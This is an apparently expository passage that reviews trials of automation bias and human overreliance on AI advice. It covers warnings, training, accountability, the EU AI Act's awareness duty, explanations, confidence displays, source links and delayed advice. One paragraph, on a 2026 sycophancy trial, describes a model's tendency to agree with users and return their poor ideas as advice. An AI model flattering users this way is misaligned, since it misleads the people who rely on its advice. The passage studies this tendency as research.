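The bowtie analyst also has to plan for errors that get past the doctor, a step that is easier to overlook with the other two approaches. But adding barriers helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the hospital asks a pharmacist to check each summary, and the doctor and pharmacist each miss half of the wrong ones. If the pharmacist uses the laboratory's records and her errors are independent of the doctor's, 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the wrong summaries get past both. If she reads only the summary, she will probably miss nearly everything the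 doctor missed, and close to 50% will still get past both. The ship's hourly chart plots also failed to provide an independent check.

None of these approaches shows how much each cause contributed, so a hospital that can make only one change still has to decide which one. Blocking summaries when the link is down would prevent a repeat of this accident, but not one in which the link works and the model misreads a current result. A phone call from the laboratory could protect the patient in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the model or on the doctor's checking.

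## Trials of warnings, training and accountability

The hospital in the discharge example could also keep its software as it is and warn the doctor about automation bias, give her some training, or tell her that she will have to answer for her mistakes. These measures are cheap, and researchers tried versions of them in flight simulations in the 1990s.

### Telling people about the bias

The most informative trial of a warning is the follow-up study with 144 students in Skitka's report to NASA. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. As in the earlier experiment, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives. One group was told they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and a second was told they must check every directive. A third group got the same instruction as the second, along with an explanation of omission and commission errors and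 how to avoid them.

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check, plus a briefing on the bias | 2.59 | 43% |

The instructions made no significant difference to omission errors. One likely reason is that nothing reminds people of the briefing when the aid misses an event, whereas a wrong directive gives them something to check and so can remind them.

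Skitka reports that the briefed group made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. The published averages and standard deviations support this for only one of the two comparisons. If the three groups were equal in size, the briefed group made 1.25 fewer errors than the group given ordinary instructions (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.1) and 0.72 fewer than the group simply ordered to check (about −0.2 to 1.7). The second comparison isolates the effect of knowing about the bias, because both of those groups were ordered to check. The full briefing therefore reduced errors, but it's less certain that explaining the bias caused the reduction.

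Later accounts disagree about this result. According to a 2001 summary of a parallel study of pilots, the briefing reduced students' omission errors. The original figures and Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, both show a reduction in commission errors, so the 2001 summary appears to name the wrong kind of error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is true if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a reader could easily take it to mean that briefing has no effect.

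Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested a warning on 93 participants, mostly students, who played personnel managers. A dashboard that supposedly used AI rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had to pick five. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it didn't recognise. Some participants were warned that similar systems had made errors and told to check all the relevant information before deciding.

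For the first job, these participants opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed ratings, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading the applicants' interviews with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the control group. But the planted errors were visible only on the pages about the applicants' backgrounds, so reading the interviews could not reveal them. Only four of the 18 measures of checking rose significantly.

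The warned participants chose applicants no better than the control group did. There was little room for improvement, since every group picked more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. The warned participants did rate their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72. Kupfer and colleagues recommend such warnings to improve decisions, but their experiment supports only the claim that warnings make people think better of their decisions.

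### Prompts and second crew members

Skitka's trial also tested an on-screen reminder, the word "Verify", which half of the crews saw with every directive. It had no significant effect. The word appeared whether the directive was right or wrong, so it didn't help crews tell which directives needed checking.

A second crew member didn't help either, which is more surprising. On average, solo and two-person crews together missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people's lapses were independent, and a pair missed an event only when both of them did, that average would mean about 43% for people flying alone and 19% for pairs. With 48 crews of each kind, a gap that wide should have shown up clearly.

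The two students' lapses were probably not independent, because they watched the same aid and each could assume that the other was watching the gauges. Skitka cites research in which members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 two-digit multiplication problems, as a stand-in for navigation and radio work, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The trial is therefore good evidence against adding a busy colleague who sees the same screen, but weaker evidence against adding someone whose only job is to check.

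In the parallel study at NASA, 48 professional pilots made the same kinds of error while flying with a partner. According to Skitka, the study had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone, so it can show that errors persist in crews but not whether a second pilot reduces them. The pilots' performance on a control leg of the flight and the importance of the event best predicted how well they did.

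### Answering for the result

The best evidence that accountability helps comes from an experiment with 181 participants that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance in a simulated flight checked the aid more and made fewer errors than those who weren't accountable for anything. Holding participants accountable for speed didn't have these benefits.

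The improvement may come from having a specific goal rather than from accountability. Telling people that they will answer for accuracy also tells them that accuracy is the goal, and people often work harder when they have a specific goal. Asking for accuracy, with no interview to follow, might produce the same result. This explanation fits the failure of accountability for speed, since a goal of speed gives people no reason to check. It fits less well with the success of accountability for overall performance, which is hardly a specific goal. A comparison group with the same goals but no one to answer to would help separate the two explanations.

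The distinction may not matter much to an employer as long as the effect holds up outside the laboratory, but the evidence for that is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students and pilots. But careful people may feel more accountable to begin with, and pilots who knew they had flown well may have been more willing to say afterwards that they felt accountable.

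The hiring experiment also had an accountability group. Kupfer and colleagues told these participants that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that the decision was their responsibility, and that they would have to explain their reasoning. The participants took in the message, since they were more likely than the control group to say that they had checked out of a sense of responsibility (3.50 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). But their logged checking did not increase significantly, and their choices were no better.

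Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect to be evaluated, so an extra reminder changes little. Their other suggestion, that accountability works when people answer for how they decide and not for the outcome, explains their result less well, because these participants expected questions about their reasoning. Pilots may also expect evaluation all the time, since they answer for their decisions as part of the job. If so, accountability would help most where people now have little of it, such as an office where nobody checks who approved what. Offering money for correct answers had a modest effect in the film-question experiments, which is also consistent with motivation being part of the problem.

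### Meeting failures in training

Manzey's group used the simulated life-support system to compare warning people that an aid can fail with letting them see it fail. In the first of two small experiments, all the trainees heard that the aid could make mistakes, but only some received wrong diagnoses during practice. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, though still incompletely. They did not watch the system more closely between alarms.

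Bahner and colleagues then reversed the design. During training, one group used an aid that failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults, and the other group had a perfect aid and a warning. After each practice unit, the experimenter went over the trainees' records with them so they knew which faults they had missed. All the trainees then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, failed to announce the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

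| | Warned only | Met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first unannounced fault are rough, since they probably represent 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Just as important, the warned group had improved by the second fault, having learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. Training of this kind may therefore do little more than let people experience their first failure in the classroom instead of on the job, but that is still very valuable if the first failure on the job could kill someone.

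The training had no effect on the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the participants followed it, with little difference between the two groups, and on average they opened only 60% of the readings needed to check the earlier diagnoses. In the first experiment, the benefit was also limited to the function that had failed. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function. That is feasible for a machine that raises alarms and names faults, but a chatbot can fail in too many ways for any course to cover.

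These experiments also didn't test how long the effect of training lasts, since training and testing took place in the same session. They didn't count the correct diagnoses that people rejected, either. Trainees who have just seen an alarm fail two times in ten might well become too suspicious of an aid that fails once a year.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in working systems as well, and telling users when they miss one. Bainbridge worried that planted errors would make operators stop trusting the system, though in the life-support experiments the loss of trust after an early failure was temporary. In a hospital, a planted error could also reach a patient if the software failed to withdraw it in time.

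### Lessons in AI literacy

Recent training tends to focus on AI literacy, a general understanding of how AI works and where it goes wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend it to reduce overreliance and suggest correcting specific misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation faithfully describes how it got its answer. They add that a benchmark score of 85% may mean little to an everyday user, so AI literacy efforts could include plain reports of how a model is likely to perform.

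In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one being trained. The 141 people who did this scored 55.2 on a self-report scale of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. The researchers think this may be because both groups learned about AI's limitations. The experiment was about resistance to persuasion, so it doesn't show whether either lesson would help people catch a wrong answer. Physicians in Pakistan who took the 20-hour course, which was far longer, still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

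*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, 2026) describes a trial closer to automation bias, on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Participants discuss a survival scenario with GPT-4o and rank items, and the researchers compare both the participants' rankings and the model's advice with an expert's ranking. The design is useful for studying sycophancy because someone who gives the model a poor idea may get it back as advice. All participants watch a video that covers sycophancy, and one group then gets deeper training and five prompting strategies. The trial can therefore show whether the extra training adds anything, but not whether a short warning is better than none.

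### The awareness duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on awareness as a safeguard against automation bias. It requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education and asylum decisions. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in its legislative history to explain why it names only this one.

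Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer (the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system) decides how many cases each overseer handles, which influences how tired they become. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but does not mention automation bias. They think courts could plausibly read the two articles together and extend the duty to deployers.

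Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the duty as a matter of giving notice. A provider might just add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. The trials suggest this would achieve little. A similar warning in the hiring experiment improved nobody's choices. Skitka's briefing did better but did not reduce omission errors, and in Bahner's experiment most people who received only a warning missed the first failure. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 as requiring measures that work, because it says that oversight must be effective. On that reading, a provider would do better to supply a practice version of its system that makes realistic mistakes.

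The duty would also be hard to enforce. A court usually looks at one or a few decisions, while researchers need many to establish a bias. An overseer who approved one wrong rejection may have just misjudged the case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look at records such as the times of each approval. Approvals three seconds apart would be strong evidence against an overseer, but similar records would have made the students in the life-support experiments look diligent if they opened every reading and still missed the contradiction.

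Often nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider defines fairness as inviting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test. An overseer could still reasonably judge the selection fair, since one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to the provider's threshold. If the overseer let the result stand, it would be very hard to prove that she had deferred to the system.

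Conversely, a provider that wants to avoid fines could design its system to make overseers doubt its output and override it more often. Both the deployer and the people affected by the decisions would then be harmed when overseers rejected correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this harm in order to keep humans in charge of decisions.

The duty does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias and require both providers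 and deployers to follow it.

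## Trials of explanations and confidence displays

Designers have tried giving people more information about each piece of advice, usually the reasons for it or the system's confidence in it. They do this because a general warning that an aid can make mistakes doesn't show which advice is wrong. Suppose an accountant asks an AI whether a client can deduct the cost of a home office, and it wrongly answers yes. If it also quotes the tax rule, she may notice that the rule covers only the self-employed. If it gives its confidence as 55%, she may look up the rule herself. The hypothesis is that people who see reasons or confidence levels will reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

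### Explanations that raise agreement

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested AI explanations on 1,626 people, using an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law school admission questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the law school questions, it was a written argument from an expert source.

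On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and with highlights added, accuracy was 88%. On both the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. One likely reason is that highlighting a favourable opening sentence leads people to stop reading before they reach the complaint at the end. Highlighting the evidence for both verdicts didn't significantly improve overall accuracy either.

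The book reviews were an exception, with highlights improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious and people learned to discount it. The comparison group also saw the AI's confidence score, so the experiment shows that explanations added nothing to that score, but it doesn't show that they are worse than an answer alone.

Studies of clinicians have had similar results. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they saw wrong recommendations with short, easily understood explanations than when they worked unaided. In 2023, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that radiologists reading mammograms tended to follow wrong AI suggestions with or without explanatory material such as heatmaps, which colour the areas that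 most influenced the AI.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier trials used tasks where checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if an AI explains its estimate of a meal's calories by listing the ingredients, a person checking it has to estimate the calories in each ingredient.

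On their account, people choose between doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer and simply accepting it, and they weigh the effort of each against what they stand to gain. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much cheaper. This is the rule for when a check pays, applied to what people actually do. Suppose someone is willing to spend up to 20 seconds making sure that an AI has found the right way out of a maze:

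| Maze and explanation | Time to solve it alone | Time to check the explanation | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, path highlighted | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | None, because the person would check anyway |
| Large maze, path highlighted | 180 seconds | 15 seconds | The person checks instead of accepting |
| Large maze, path described in words | 180 seconds | 90 seconds | None, because checking still takes too long |

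These times are invented, but the experiments followed the same plan. A simulated AI chose one of a maze's four exits and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it showed went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50) but not in the smallest (10 by 10). In the second, directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than highlights did, and were no better than giving no explanation. In a later experiment, there was less overreliance when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

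Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected highlights to help in the medium-sized mazes too, but this prediction failed. They suggest that these mazes may not have been hard enough. That is plausible, but their account doesn't specify how much effort an explanation must save before people change their behavior, so a failed prediction like this one is too easy to explain away. The study's main strength is that the researchers varied the effort of checking directly instead of comparing different studies.

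The most striking result was that overreliance fell to 0% when the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue. Only 15 people saw this version, and each was shown about three wrong answers, so the true rate could well be a few percent. The design also has a practical problem, because a system that can detect where its own path goes through a wall could withhold the answer instead.

### Explanations that people can verify

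Fok and Weld (2023) make a related argument in *In Search of Verifiability*, where they hold that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare the maze path to the solution of a hard computing problem, which may take a very long time to find but little time to check. By contrast, a list of the factors behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may describe the AI's calculation perfectly, but the judge still can't tell whether the prediction is true. They argue that, for this purpose, it hardly matters whether an explanation describes the AI's workings faithfully.

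Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation was also enough to achieve this.

The pattern may be weaker than it looks. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and four of the five successes involved answering questions, so the type of task could account for some of the difference. Verification can also lead people to reject correct answers. In a maze, a path through a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but another path may lead to the same exit. Likewise, the accountant's AI could quote the wrong rule in support of the right answer, and rejecting the answer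 for that reason alone would be underreliance.

### Confidence displays from icing to drones

A confidence display can show where a check is most likely to find an error, though it doesn't reduce the effort of checking. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such a display with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence updated continually. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

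In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) point out that the aid in the icing experiment was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots could therefore do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, which some said they did.

In their own experiment, 131 students chose between two plans for sending drones and other uncrewed vehicles on missions. The aid was right 75% of the time. Some students also saw a label saying that it was "highly confident", which meant 90% accuracy, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60%. The labels affected what they did:

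| Label | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |

But students with the labels did no better overall than those without them, and the averages work out to about 84% to 85% of missions correct in both groups. The contrast with the pilots makes sense, because rejecting advice without checking it is a good policy when the advice is right 25% of the time. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than a coin toss, so a label can help only if it leads people to check more effectively.

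The same students saw more of the aid's reasoning in one half of the session than in the other. Seeing more of it raised their acceptance of correct advice from 86% to 91%, but they rejected wrong advice about equally often in both halves (72% and 73%). The added reasoning therefore made the aid more useful but did not remedy automation bias.

### When the confidence signal is wrong

A confidence signal is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence turn out to be right about 80% of the time. A badly calibrated signal can do more harm than no signal, because people stop checking the answers it marks as safe. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a person catches 90% of the errors in the answers she checks. Without labels she checks every second answer. With labels she checks only those marked "unsure":

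| Labels | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 45 | 55 |
| "Unsure" on 200 answers, 80 of them wrong | 200 | 72 | 28 |
| "Unsure" on 200 answers, 20 of them wrong | 200 | 18 | 82 |

In the last row, 10% of the answers are wrong whether or not they carry the label, so the label doesn't help her find the errors, yet it has led her to cut her checking by more than half. Even a perfectly calibrated AI might not help her decide which answers to check, because it could report 90% confidence in every one of them.

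*Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper, concludes that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely on wrong answers.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, tested the effect of uncertain wording on 404 people answering yes-or-no medical questions. A fictional AI search engine was right on half of them. The researchers added the uncertain wording to some answers at random, so it gave no clue to which were wrong. People's own answers were correct at these rates:

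| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without uncertain wording | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 88.7% | 40.1% |

Overall accuracy was 63.9% with the plain AI and 72.8% with "I'm not sure, but...", a significant improvement. The other wording had a smaller effect that was not significant. People without any AI did best, at 74.2%.

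These rates allow a rough estimate of how good the AI would have to be before it helped. If people's habits stayed the same, the plain AI would need to be right about 75% of the time for its users to match people without it. With "I'm not sure, but...", about 58% would be enough:

- plain AI: (64.7 − 33.0) / [(64.7 − 33.0) + (88.5 − 77.9)] ≈ 75%
- "I'm not sure, but...": (64.7 − 47.8) / [(64.7 − 47.8) + (90.2 − 77.9)] ≈ 58%

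Although the signal was random, it helped, apparently by making people more careful in general. People who saw "I'm not sure, but..." on some answers also did better on wrong answers without it (43.6%, compared with 33.0% for the plain AI). That is useful with an AI that is wrong half the time. With a better one it could do harm, since "It's not clear, but..." cut people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions the AI had answered correctly.

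Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer medical questions with a language model that was again right half the time. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the argument, and others saw uncertain words highlighted. None of the displays, including the more detailed ones, significantly changed participants' accuracy.

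Highlighting words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The highlights were based on each word's probability, which is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model may split probability between two synonyms in a true sentence, yet assign high probability to every word in a false one. A false sentence with no highlights may then look safe.

People who saw scores for each step opened the model's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores. They also searched the web less. Yet the two groups accepted wrong answers about equally often (51.9% with step scores and 51.7% without any). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the clear layout let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, the scores saved them effort here without making them less accurate, but they could easily misjudge an answer if the scores were wrong and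 only the source could settle the question.

### Sources and reasoning traces

Links to sources have done better than explanations at reducing overreliance on language models. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model:

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
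|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

This fits fairly well with the idea that people accept fewer wrong answers when checking takes less effort. A link makes evidence quicker to find, while an explanation from the model often adds more claims to check. The exception is an explanation that contradicts itself, because a reader can spot the flaw without looking anything up. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent.

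But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. On questions the model got wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time when they clicked and 24.2% when they didn't, though this may be because more careful people clicked more. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of sources supplied by language models.

Many newer models produce a reasoning trace, a long text that resembles step-by-step working, before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed these traces to people who had finished high school but probably could not solve the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The study had five groups of 25 people, and half of the model's answers were wrong.

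| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. People who saw traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments on both sides. Two-sided arguments did produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but the groups were so small that the 7.3-point drop from the answer-only group could easily be due to chance.

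The participants had no practical way to verify the answers, so the checking-cost account would predict little improvement in rejecting wrong ones, which is roughly what happened. Reasoning traces may be hard to check even for people with the right knowledge. In the user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found summaries easier to follow than raw traces, and verifiably correct traces easiest of all. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes testing whether people can find the faulty step in an argument, which measures verification more directly than whether they accept the answer.

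*PaperTrail* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the account. Its interface matches each claim in a model's answer about research papers with the evidence for it, which ought to make checking much easier. The 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The study may have been too small to detect a change, and some people may have trusted the interface because it looked transparent.

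Overall, the recent trials support the account's claim that explanations help little when people can't use them to check the answer. The evidence that easier checking reduces overreliance is weaker outside the maze tasks, because none of these trials varied the effort of checking while keeping the rest of the information the same. Sources that were one click away couldn't help participants who ignored the links, and those participants had little reason to make the effort, since everyone received the same $3.75.

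## Trials of forcing functions, advice order and friction

Sources and explanations help only people who look at them. Cognitive forcing functions instead change the order of work so that people think first. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement that the doctor rule out an alternative.

### Holding back the advice

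Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing functions on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. For each picture of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its mistakes came from failing to recognise that ingredient, so participants could catch them by comparing its list of ingredients with the picture.

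Each participant used two of several designs. The simple ones showed the advice at once, with figures for how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. Three other designs initially withheld the same advice and explanation. In the first, people saw the advice only if they clicked a button. In the second, they answered alone, then saw the advice and could update their answer. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the picture.

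These are the results for picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Holding back the advice reduced overreliance by 16 points, but people still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. The benefit was also smaller for the whole task. When the replacement had to match the AI's as well, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time instead of 30%, but the difference was not significant.

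Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the designs probably did some harm when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report those questions separately, but their averages allow a rough estimate:

- advice at once: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% correct when the AI was right
- advice held back: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

The 5-point loss on three quarters of the questions nearly cancels out the 19-point gain on the other quarter. On these figures, the designs would do more harm than good with an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time.

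The researchers found no significant differences among the three designs, so the trial can't show whether deciding first works better than clicking a button or waiting. The trial also took participants only 15 minutes on average, and someone who has to wait 30 seconds for every recommendation, all day, may well read email during the wait instead of thinking about the decision.

### Lower ratings and uneven benefits

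Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the average ratings differed only slightly. On five-point scales, trust averaged 3.72 with the advice held back and 3.91 with it shown at once, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant, but people found the designs that held back advice significantly more complex (2.95 versus 2.64).

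The main evidence for the trade-off is that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but this correlation could occur with any design.

The researchers' conclusion that people with a high need for cognition benefited more comes from dividing the participants into two halves:

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
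| Followed its choice of ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Got both choices right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

The first figure in each pair is for advice shown at once and the second for advice held back. Both halves got significantly better at picking the right ingredient, by similar amounts. In the other two rows, the change was significant only in the high half. But the researchers tested each half separately, and a significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the benefit differed between them.

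The table also counts against Romeo and Conti's view that need for cognition protects people from automation bias. When the advice was shown immediately, the half of participants with higher need for cognition followed wrong advice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the lower half. The lower half made more mistakes of their own, so they may have paid less attention to both the AI and the task.

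### Judging before the AI does

The order of advice matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and an official then confirms or changes each rating. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, report that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. Officials might have chosen many of the same ratings without seeing the system's.

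Agudo and colleagues simulated this process with 150 people in Spain, who judged three defendants. In each case, the witness statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictional AI rated the probability of guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first.

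In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. After the first group had seen the rating, only 43% of their final decisions were right, compared with 34% in the other group, who had confirmed or changed the rating. This difference was not significant. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, people who judged first again made better initial judgements, but 31% of them made the right final decision in all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 30% of the others.

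Few people adopted the wrong rating outright. In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 who had judged first did. However, the published counts imply that another 32 ended up choosing "medium", although the evidence pointed clearly one way. Counting only the people who agreed with the AI would miss most of its influence.

The task's layout may have weakened the benefit of judging first. In the last step, people confirmed or modified the AI's rating, so the default was that rating instead of their own answer. Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. A first judgement may be more useful if people can keep it unless they see a reason to change it.

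### Clinging to a wrong first answer

People also anchor on answers they have already given. This can protect them from a commission error when the AI is wrong, but it can stop them from accepting a correction. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) calls the second effect conservatism bias.

A procedure that makes people more likely to keep their own answer, by the same amount whether they or the aid is right, does net harm whenever the aid is more accurate than the person. In the earlier example, only the radiographer was right in 14 of 100 cases, and only the aid was right in 24. If a new procedure made her ten percentage points more likely to keep her own answer in both kinds of case, she would keep 1.4 more correct answers but miss 2.4 more corrections, a net loss of one correct answer per 100 cases.

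In one of their two studies, Cabitza and colleagues had 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnose 20 heart tracings with an AI that was right 70% of the time:

| | Before seeing the AI | Answered first, then saw the AI | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| Experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

The experts who answered before seeing the AI's advice gained only two percentage points in accuracy from it. They had missed 34% of cases on their own. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI was right on about 70% of those cases, so they could have gained almost 24 points. The small gain fits conservatism bias, although it is a net figure and could hide some correct answers that the experts abandoned after seeing the advice.

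The readers who saw the AI first were different people, and nobody measured how well they did alone. The two groups had a similar mix of expertise, but one may have been more skilled. Cabitza and colleagues' other study avoided this problem, because each of its 12 radiologists read knee scans in both orders. The AI was right 80% of the time. Seeing it first was significantly better on average, but nearly all of the advantage came from scans with a heatmap:

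| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Less expert, no heatmap | 84% | 81% |
| More expert, no heatmap | 85% | 85% |
| Less expert, with heatmap | 73% | 83% |
| More expert, with heatmap | 80% | 86% |

Without a heatmap, the order made little difference. With so few radiologists, the comparisons between individual rows are uncertain.

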